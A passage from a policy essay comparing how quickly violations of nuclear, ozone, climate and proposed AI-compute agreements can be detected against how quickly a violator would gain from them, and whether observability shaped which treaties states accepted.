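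Suppose inspectors visit once a month, each visit has a 50 percent chance of finding a violation, and the parties need another month to confirm it and respond. If the violator needs 13 months to gain its advantage, twelve visits come early enough, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.98 percent. If the violator needs four months, three visits count and the chance is 87.5 percent. If it needs two months, only one visit counts and the chance is 50 percent. The same inspections are nearly certain to work for one agreement and no better than a coin toss for another. (A faster violator raised the detection rate needed in Coe and Vaynman's model for much the same reason.)

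This calculation assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding the violation. If the violation is at an undeclared site, even twelve visits to the declared site won't find it.

### How soon inspectors should notice missing uranium

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, so they are larger than the smallest amounts that can explode.

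The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden removal of nuclear material. The agency may allow more time for detection in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
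|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The one-month goal for detecting missing metal does not ensure that inspectors find cheating in time. A state could remove the metal the day after an inspection and finish the bomb parts almost three weeks before the next one. But the estimate of 7 to 10 days for making the parts assumes that the state has already built the factories, practiced the process and tested the bomb's other components. It also leaves out final assembly. A month may be soon enough to catch a state that has prepared less.

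More frequent checks would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms. The 2001 glossary gives 5 percent or less as the usual false alarm rate for statistical tests of the accounts. At 5 percent, twelve independent tests a year would give an honest state a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so inspectors need time to confirm what they find.

### Why the last steps of enrichment are quick

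Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 5 percent uranium-235 removes about 120 of these, so a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for bomb material.

The table shows a hypothetical plant that needs a year to turn natural uranium into enough 90 percent enriched uranium for one bomb. The figures come from the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 and the plant has enough starting material.

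| Starting material | Other atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 140 | 0% | 12 months |
| 5% | 19 | 71% | 3.5 months |
| 20% | 4 | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 0.7 | 98% | 9 days |

Twice as many centrifuges would halve each of these times. Negotiators can therefore lengthen breakout time by limiting the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stock or its enrichment level. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited all three.

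### Iran: from a year to less than a week

Specialists on Iran usually define breakout more narrowly, as the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* puts that time at two to three months before the deal and one year under it.

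The deal let Iran hold up to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. That amount contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so to make a bomb Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. Inspectors could ask for daily access to the main enrichment site at Natanz. If they had found a violation there within days, other governments would have had most of a year to respond.

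The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. In April 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that Iran could ship out the uranium and remove the centrifuges but would keep the knowledge it had gained. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran needed "probably less than one week" to make enough material for a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a return to the deal would have lengthened that time, but not to a full year. Even if the United States had stayed in, it would have started to shrink, because some limits were due to begin expiring in January 2026.

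Inspectors monitored Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium fairly well during these years. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. Other governments watched the stock grow for four years without agreeing on an effective response. The IAEA's board was also slow to reach a formal judgment. It found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities on June 12, 2025, citing failures to cooperate since 2019.

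### From enough material to a usable weapon

At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contains at most 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. The IAEA director general likewise warned that Iran could make as many as ten bombs, though he added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

After enriching the uranium to 90 percent, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and shape it into a core. It would also need a workable design and explosives that compress the core evenly. The Congressional Research Service (2023) thought Iran might need more experience in producing uranium metal. American intelligence agencies estimated before June 2025 that Iran would need three to six months in total to enrich the uranium and build the bomb, according to Middle East Eye (2026).

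Those extra months are less useful to other governments than they seem, because inspectors have a good chance of noticing uranium missing from a declared store but little chance of finding the workshop where somebody is machining it. The estimate of less than a week also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, where the Congressional Research Service thought inspectors would almost certainly detect the attempt. It thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants, and an outsider can't calculate a breakout time for those without knowing how many centrifuges they contain.

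### After the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. An agreement in September to restart inspections lasted until November 20, when Iran declared it void. Israel National News, citing an IAEA document from February 2026, reports that Iran let inspectors into nearly all of the undamaged facilities at least once. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September.

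IAEA inspectors have not seen Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent since the first attacks. They should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but they have not done so for almost 18 months. The IAEA says it can't determine the stock's size or location. Before the attacks, Iran kept some of the uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. In early 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, but such images can't show what the vehicles carried.

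Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency has also had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it can't say how many centrifuges Iran has.

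The missing stock matters because finishing its enrichment would take little equipment. An efficient plant drawing 29 kilowatts would need a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb from natural uranium, but in principle only about nine days from uranium already enriched to 60 percent. Iran's centrifuges are less efficient, but even a plant that used them would be hard to find.

American intelligence now estimates that Iran needs nine months to a year to build a bomb, and Slattery, Landay and Banco report that the fighting in 2026 did not change this estimate. Breakout time is several months longer than before the attacks, but the attacks also ended regular checks on the most dangerous material, so the detection delay has gone from about a month to an unknown length. Intelligence agencies may still notice an attempt, as they have before, but it is far from clear that the margin between detection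 delay and breakout time has improved.

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. Later that month the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Each position makes some sense, because a state that expects bombing has a reason to hide its uranium, and its enemies have more reason to bomb when they can't see it.

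### Why late detection matters less for ozone and climate

Scientists published evidence of secret CFC-11 production in May 2018, more than five years after emissions began to rise. That delay is much longer than any nuclear agreement could tolerate.

Detecting the cheating late did limited damage because the gas accumulates slowly. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year for six years is 78,000 tonnes. The total amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling by roughly 50,000 tonnes a year, so the cheating set back that decline by about a year and a half. The ozone layer's recovery should be delayed by less, since CFC-11 is only one of the gases that damage it. However, some of the illegal CFC-11 is still in foam and will leak out later.

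The production would have done more harm to the ozone layer if it had gone undetected for decades. Dhomse and colleagues (2019), in *Nature Communications*, estimated that ten years of it might delay the end of the Antarctic ozone hole by a few years, and that the delay would be well over a decade if total emissions continued at 67,000 tonnes a year.

Climate agreements can also tolerate slow detection. Even an honest government's first transparency report under the Paris Agreement could reveal excess emissions from January 2022 almost three years after they occurred. If a large country secretly emitted a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year above its target for five years, the extra 5 billion tonnes would warm the planet by about 0.002 °C, based on the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes.

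A country that cheats on emissions saves money on energy in the years before it is caught, but it gains no sudden power over other countries. Those countries can still respond afterwards with trade measures or, as under the Kyoto Protocol, a demand for deeper cuts. Late detection still does harm, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and a coal plant built during the delay may run for decades. The main danger is that many countries cheat, or lose interest in their own targets because they suspect others of cheating.

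### The length of a training run

The table compares delays across the regimes. For AI it uses the earlier example of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 29,000 H100 chips.

| Violation | Until other parties know | Until the violator gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmuffled underground nuclear test above 1 kiloton | Hours, or weeks if they need radioactive gas to confirm it | Usually years, since the tested design still has to go into production |
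| Extra warheads on submarine missiles | Months if satellites detect unusual activity, otherwise perhaps never | Many months |
| 60 percent uranium taken from a declared store | About a month with normal inspections | Months for a first bomb |
| Secret CFC-11 production | More than five years | At once, but only as cheaper foam |
| Emissions above a climate target | Two to three years | At once, but only as cheaper energy |
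| Training run at a closely monitored site | Seconds to a day in early experiments | 100 days |
| Training run at a hidden site | Unknown | 100 days |

Wasil and colleagues want monitors to detect a violation before it gives a state any meaningful advantage in AI. Routine nuclear inspections would often be too slow for that. Krawec notes that the IAEA evaluates each state's nuclear program about once a year. If a 100-day training run started on a random date, a yearly evaluation would have only a 27 percent chance of falling within it. Some states voluntarily send the IAEA extra reports every quarter or month, which allows faster follow-up. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly volunteer summaries of the computation they use, though a violator would presumably omit the secret run.

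Now suppose the parties need 30 days to confirm a violation and 30 to stop it, so they have to find it in the first 40 days. If each visit has a 50 percent chance of finding the violation, monthly inspections would catch it soon enough in 50 percent of cases and weekly inspections in 97 percent.

Confirming cheating may take longer than thirty days. The fate of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips was still disputed a year after Nvidia's audit. Stopping a training run could be quick at a declared site, where inspectors might be able to switch off the chips. At a hidden site, the parties would have to persuade the government to stop, or resort to sabotage or an attack.

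A violator with more chips can also finish sooner. With 290,000 H100s, the same run would take ten days, and Colossus 2 could do it in two. A state that used its largest declared data center for a forbidden run would leave no time for an international meeting. The parties could lengthen breakout time by limiting the size of each data center, much as the 2015 deal limited centrifuges. Otherwise they would need continuous monitoring and an agreed response that begins immediately.

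### When a run ends

Stopping a run late may achieve little. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a violator who loses the data center on day 90 could resume from the latest copy somewhere else. The last tenth of the run would take 2,900 H100s another 100 days and draw about 4 megawatts, little enough that satellites might miss the site.

Once training is complete, the violator can send a 1-terabyte file of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Destroying one copy of the weights would then leave the others, whereas Iran's missing uranium may still be found or destroyed. The parties could no longer prevent the model from existing, but they could still restrict the chips available to run it, punish the violator or prepare defenses.

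### Could a short lead be decisive?

How much the deadline matters depends on what a violator could do with a few months' lead. One view is that the lead would grow, because an advanced model can help develop its successor. Suppose the other parties discover the violation when the training run ends and need 100 days to train an equal model. If the violator's model triples the speed of its research, the violator makes 300 days of ordinary progress in that time. It might use that progress to break into its rivals' computers or design better weapons before they catch up.

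The recent pace of AI development somewhat supports this view. AI already does part of the research at the leading developers, so the dispute is about how much it speeds up that research. The computation used in the largest training runs has also been doubling about every six months. At that rate, a violator who exceeded the limit sixteenfold would get, in one run, an increase in computation that would otherwise take two years.

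The other view is that the rest of the world could catch up quickly. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, probably in H100-equivalents, which is about 700 times as many as the violator in the example has. With 1 percent of those chips, the other parties could repeat the 100-day run in about two weeks. A hidden stock of old chips would also fall further behind each year. Better software doesn't immediately produce factories or weapons, and many experiments take time however good the model is.

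The second view seems stronger for a small hidden project, unless the project's model speeds up research enormously. It is weaker for a state that openly quits the agreement and uses all its data centers, since few rivals could match the computing power of the United States. Such an exit is also getting faster, because the largest sites keep growing and should finish a training run of a given size sooner each year.

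Catching up also helps only if the danger is that a rival gets ahead. Some parties would sign because they fear that nobody can control such a model. Building a second one in another country would not make them safer, so they need cheating to be found before the first training run ends, however short the violator's lead.

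## Did observability decide which agreements were made?

Proposals for AI treaties usually assume that governments will accept a limit only if they can check whether others keep it. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, for example, argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether it can be verified. It is easier to test the stronger claim that states limit the things they can observe, and only those. That claim would be wrong if states often limited things they couldn't observe, or often failed to limit things that worried them and were easy to observe.

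Several agreements fit the claim that observability decided which agreements were made. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, SALT I froze launchers but not warheads, and the Montreal Protocol limited production instead of emissions. But these agreements also fit another explanation, that states give up what they can do without. After 1963 the nuclear powers went on developing weapons underground. SALT I let both sides put more warheads on each missile, and Du Pont hoped to sell substitutes for CFCs. Agreements are more useful for telling the two explanations apart if they covered things that states could easily give up but were hard to check, or things that were easy to check but hard to give up.

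### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspectors. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the United States and the Soviet Union removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft that led to the convention. Leaving out research fits the idea that observability decided what was agreed, since a laboratory studying a disease looks much the same whatever its purpose. But the convention kept the ban on development, which was nearly as hard to check.

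American officials knew this. Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1974 that verification was difficult in closed societies, particularly for development. He still recommended ratification in his *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, arguing that the weapons were of doubtful military use, morally repugnant, and likely to cause a secret arms race unless banned. The United States had already destroyed its own. Iklé said verification therefore mattered less, but warned senators not to treat the convention as a precedent for other weapons.

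Coe and Vaynman's model gives a similar result. With the numbers used earlier, if being armed is worth 5 to a violator, the other side has to detect about 42 percent of unfinished secret efforts. If it is worth only 1.2, the deal holds even with no detection, because the violator would lose the benefits of the deal once its weapons became known. (The model assumes that a successful effort always becomes known. The Soviet program stayed officially secret for years.)

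Soviet leaders evidently valued biological weapons more than Iklé did. Leitenberg reports that they approved a massive expansion of their program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention. The program eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The lack of verification may even have made the convention more attractive to them, since a government that plans to cheat prefers a treaty nobody can check. Still, their delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, so Iklé judged the danger to his own country more accurately than the danger to its European allies.

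The Soviet Union continued to violate the Biological Weapons Convention after the United States and Britain learned of the violation. The director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989, and between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the program, without success. Russia admitted to the program in 1992 and promised access to its military laboratories, but the talks on access ended in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, according to Leitenberg.

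Governments had negotiated on chemical and biological weapons together until Britain proposed treating them separately. Both kinds of weapon are hard to tell from civilian products, so observability doesn't explain why only the biological ban was ready in 1972. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale and wanted to keep them. The chemical ban came only in 1993, and it included intrusive inspections.

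Governments later tried to add verification to the biological convention, but the United States withdrew its support in 2001. It argued that the proposed measures would miss secret work with small amounts of deadly pathogens but reveal military and commercial secrets, according to *Verification Yearbook 2002* from VERTIC, a London research group on verification. Daley adds that the parties also disagreed about biodefense and export controls. A review conference in 2022 set up a working group that can discuss verification again (Dando and Whitby, 2024). Poor observability didn't prevent the convention, but it is probably one reason the convention still has no inspectors.

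### Kyoto's caps on calculated emissions

The Kyoto Protocol put binding caps on emissions that governments calculated themselves. Negotiators included methane and nitrous oxide, even though these are much harder to estimate than carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. They left out fuel for international flights and shipping, which governments can count from sales, because they couldn't agree on which country should be responsible for the emissions.

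The list of countries that accepted caps fits the claim even worse. The United States had one of the world's best emissions inventories but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 its Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no new commitments for developing countries. Russia had less reliable statistics but ratified in 2004. Its cap was its 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 as Soviet industry collapsed, so complying would cost it almost nothing. The cost of compliance explains both decisions better than data quality does.

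Observability did affect how the parties checked the caps. In a preface to VERTIC's yearbook, the head of the climate convention's secretariat explains that Kyoto's reporting rules were stricter than those of other environmental agreements because its targets were legally binding. Cutting emissions could affect trade and competitiveness, so governments wanted evidence that others were doing their share.

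### Better monitoring without stronger commitments

Monitoring of nuclear tests improved for decades while political relations repeatedly improved and worsened. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* pointed out in 1985 that solved technical problems stay solved, but détente can become confrontation almost overnight. According to Gallagher's *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. This statement is unusually direct evidence that something other than verification was preventing a ban.

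In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Some opponents doubted the monitoring, while others feared that American warheads would become unreliable without tests. A commentary printed in the Congressional Record (1999) the day before the vote predicted that the treaty would fail because Senator Richard Lugar had found it incompatible with American security.

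Another obstacle is the treaty's rule for entering into force, which requires all 44 named states to ratify it. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would is about 10 percent. For the 1963 treaty, which only three states had to ratify, it would be 86 percent. The comprehensive ban's legal status is therefore a poor measure of how well it has worked. No state except North Korea has announced a nuclear test since 1998.

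If observability decided which agreements were made, better emissions data should have made stronger limits possible. Under the Paris Agreement, many more countries report their emissions by common methods than under Kyoto, but none has to meet its target. Cost and domestic politics explain much of why the targets aren't binding. A binding American target would have needed the approval of a Senate that was almost certain to refuse it, and China and India didn't want binding caps either. The weaker obligations may also have contributed to the better reporting, since the promise of no penalties helped make the review acceptable.

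The table sorts the cases by how easy the thing is to observe and how costly it seemed to give up.

| | Fairly cheap to give up | Costly to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to observe | Tests in the air: banned in 1963. CFCs: almost entirely phased out | Large underground tests: total ban signed in 1996 but not in force. Fossil carbon dioxide: binding caps for some states, then self-chosen targets |
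| Hard to observe | Biological weapons, as American officials saw them: banned without verification | Stored warheads of the nuclear powers: no limit |

In these six cases, how much states would have to give up predicts whether they accepted a lasting, binding limit better than observability does. Observability seems to matter more for whether they complied. Air measurements exposed the secret CFC-11 production and the emissions then fell, while the Soviet biological weapons program continued until at least 1992. But six cases is a small sample, and once a government has agreed to a limit, it is easy to conclude that it gave up little.

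### Monitoring that grew after the commitment

The claim assumes that states can observe something before they agree to limit it. Often much of the monitoring came later.

Many states promised not to build nuclear weapons long before they accepted checks that went beyond what they declared. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment program, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. Until then they had in practice checked only what states declared. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement under which a state gives the agency more information and wider access. About 140 states now have one in force.

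Governments also adopted the climate agreements before settling how to report on them. They adopted Kyoto's caps in 1997 but settled the detailed rules for reporting and review only in 2001. They adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 and most of its reporting rules in 2018. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, included reporting from the start, and scientists had been measuring CFCs in the air since the early 1970s. The parties added import and export licensing ten years after adopting the protocol, once smuggling had shown that the yearly reports were not enough.

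An agreement can improve monitoring by giving inspectors a legal right to enter, a budget and, after a failure, a reason to ask for more. Treaties could therefore closely match today's monitoring because they produced it, so it is fairer to compare each treaty with what states could observe when they signed. By that test, the 1963 ban and SALT I still support the claim that observability decided which agreements were made, because the instruments already existed. The comprehensive test ban supports it to some extent, since scientists had worked on its monitoring for almost twenty years, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports it much less.

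When monitoring is added to an agreement later, the states that most need checking can refuse it. The Additional Protocol is voluntary. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

### Who decides what is adequate

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has studied the test ban negotiations, argues that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. In her 1990 dissertation, she finds that states agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the treaty and think that workable checks won't cost too much. Opponents make the real difficulties of verification worse to block the treaty.

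In her chapter of VERTIC's yearbook, Gallagher adds that governments can make the same verification demand for opposite reasons. A government may insist on strict inspections because it wants to be sure of compliance or because it wants the talks to fail. It may ask for weak ones because it badly wants an agreement, has secrets to protect, or doesn't intend to accept real limits. An official statement that talks failed over verification is therefore weak evidence that verification was the cause.

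Daley's example from the test ban debate is muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, how hard the cavity was to dig, and whether the digging or leaking gas would reveal the test. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and argued that any remaining chance of it was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but science alone couldn't determine how much risk to accept.

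Daley objects to the purely political view because instruments still set bounds. They have detection limits, their false alarm rates can be measured, and evading them takes resources. In 1963 a senator could argue about whether a small secret underground test mattered, but could hardly claim that a large atmospheric test would go unnoticed. Politics decides the wide range of cases between such extremes. The United States accepted no inspections for biological weapons while demanding them for other weapons, and Iklé openly gave military value as a reason.

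Gallagher's explanation can't be disproved if the only evidence that governments wanted a treaty is that they signed it. Testing it requires separate evidence of what they wanted, such as internal papers or statements like the Reagan administration's.

### Four studies of one treaty database

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden invited about 60 people to spend two days analyzing its database of arms control agreements. Four of the resulting studies are relevant to whether observability decided which agreements were made, but none tests this directly.

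Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, asked whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections start automatically
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent
- provisions on national technical means

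The first two had a weight of 2, the next two 1.5, and the last two less. START I scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57, the INF Treaty at 54 and the 2015 Iran deal at 49. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged 14 points more than the others, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another, scored 36. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. One such condition was that the United States and the Soviet Union were equally able to demand strict checks of each other.

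The score measures what a treaty's text provides, not how easily states can observe compliance. The 1963 test ban doesn't mention verification, although tests in the air are easy to detect. The ranking is also odd in places. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers enter any part of Antarctica at any time, yet it scored 17, slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used 128 agreements to study why states sign treaties and then don't ratify them. They found no statistically significant link between the gap from signature to ratification and the number of verification mechanisms, the provisions for handling disputes and violations, or whether the treaty had two parties or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The researchers suspect domestic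 politics is the reason, but they base this on individual cases and earlier research because they can't show it from their data.

Russia signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992 but ratified it only in 2001, after the politics had changed but with the same verification terms. VERTIC's yearbook attributes ratification to quiet diplomacy, President Putin's growing influence over the parliament, and test flights that included Russian legislators. It also mentions the decline of Russia's own spy satellites, which may have made Russia more willing to accept flights over its territory in return for flights of its own.

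A larger problem is that these samples include only agreements that states concluded, so researchers can't use them to work out how often proposals succeeded. In an invented example, researchers find 30 treaties on things that are easy to observe and 5 on things that are hard to observe. If states had proposed 50 of each kind, 60 percent of the easy proposals and 10 percent of the hard ones succeeded, so observability probably mattered a great deal. If they had proposed 90 easy ones and 15 hard ones, a third of each kind succeeded, and observability made no difference.

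The ratification study has a similar limit. Governments that couldn't tolerate the inspections would probably have refused to sign or had the inspections removed first, so the signed treaties are those whose inspections were already acceptable. A better test would include failed proposals. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, has compiled a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, but researchers would still have to score how observable each proposed limit was at the time. Even that dataset would miss ideas that governments dropped because they thought nobody could verify them.

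### Whether, what and how

Observability could affect whether states reach an agreement, what the agreement limits, and how they check compliance. The evidence is weakest for the first effect. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official and critic of arms control, argues that no meaningful agreement with Russia and China is possible, however good the monitoring, because they want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control works best between states that don't need it, such as the United States and Britain.

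But rivals have signed many arms treaties. Trachtenberg answers that the Soviet Union used them to gain an advantage and often cheated. This may be a reason to regret the treaties, but it doesn't explain why rivals signed some and not others. Observability may partly explain this. The best evidence that observability sometimes affects whether an agreement happens is still the 1979 agreement on missiles, which the rivals signed while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalled.

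The evidence is stronger that observability helps to explain what states limit. The clearest case is the 1963 test ban, which exempted underground tests. Observability explains much less about how many weapons each side may have. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that states also use treaties to gain a military advantage. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain pressed Japan to accept six tons of major warships for every ten that each of them was allowed. Foreign observers could estimate the tonnage, but the ratio came from bargaining power.

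How states check an agreement depends on the number of parties as well as on observability. Two of the Uppsala teams studied the same 99 verification mechanisms, from treaties made between 1959 and 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that in treaties between two parties, the parties did the checking themselves in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties with more parties, they did so in 53 percent of mechanisms, and international bodies did the rest. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and that a government finds it harder to dismiss an international body's findings as politically motivated.

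They also found that all 17 clauses against interfering with national technical means or hiding things from them were in two-party treaties. Most of these treaties were between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, and both sides had satellites to protect. Few other governments had satellites for most of the period.

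## Which limits on AI could be checked, and with what access

Some proposed limits on AI would be much easier to check than others. The table sorts seven proposals by what monitors would have to observe, from chips, which are physical objects, to research, which may leave only notes and a few small experiments.

| Proposed limit | What outsiders can see | Access that monitors need | Ready today? | Closest older case |
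|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI chips only at monitored sites | Data centers above about 10 megawatts | Entry to declared sites and a right to search elsewhere | For large sites | Missiles at declared bases |
| Register every chip | Rough production and trade totals | Factory records and counts at data centers | For new chips, if the producing countries cooperate | IAEA accounts of uranium |
| Give notice of large training runs | The building, but not the work inside | Declarations and data center records | Notice yes, checking it only in part | New START notifications |
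| Cap the size of training runs | The building, but not the number of operations | Power meters, logs and re-running of samples | Early experiments only | The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests |
| Test models before release | The released model | The model before its release | Yes, but the tests are unreliable | Tests on warheads that the host presents |
| Stop weights from spreading | Published weights, but not private copies | Control over everything that leaves the data center | Mostly designs | The centrifuge designs that Khan took |
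| Ban some kinds of research | Published papers | Researchers, their code and their logs | Interviews and whistleblower programs | The Biological Weapons Convention |

Governments can also offer access to chips in exchange for AI regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that only states with approved AI rules may import advanced chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

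A duty to give notice of large training runs does not itself limit them, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. But the duty would make a cap easier to enforce. Suppose an agreement requires notice of runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. If monitors discover an undeclared run clearly larger than 10<sup>22</sup>, they have found a violation even if they can't show that the run exceeded 10<sup>24</sup>.

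An article in War on the Rocks calls a limit on training computation the most straightforward to verify, because data centers are visible and an agreement could require logs from them. The long argument over whether Soviet nuclear tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit is a reason for some caution about that claim.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong recommends that third parties test the safety of AI models before release, in a way that others can repeat. These tests would show how a model behaves, but a developer could submit one model and use another privately. The tests would also come too late for a government that fears the training itself.

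### The draft agreement of November 2025

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligent AI, combine most of these limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft sets these rules for training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
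| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The last rule deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them.

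Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

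Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because so few could hardly break the ban. Running very efficiently, they would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. But no outside observer can find groups of chips that small. According to the draft, data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. For those with 1,000 chips, the difficulty is unclear, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. To find the smaller sites, the draft relies on each government to search its own territory, using sales records, interviews and the police, while foreign inspectors watch. These searches should find chips that a company hides from its government, but not chips that the government itself hides. With 1,000 hidden H100s, a government could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month.

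The draft agreement's main remedy for hidden sites is the challenge inspection. Inspectors could make up to 20 a year in each country, and the host would have to let them in within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council must first approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the inspected state no such veto. A veto would arouse suspicion, but Iraq's obstruction showed that such suspicion can be wrong.

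The draft also assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. After two years at that rate, 16 hidden chips could train a model in 81 days that would take them two years today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

### Checking a ban on research

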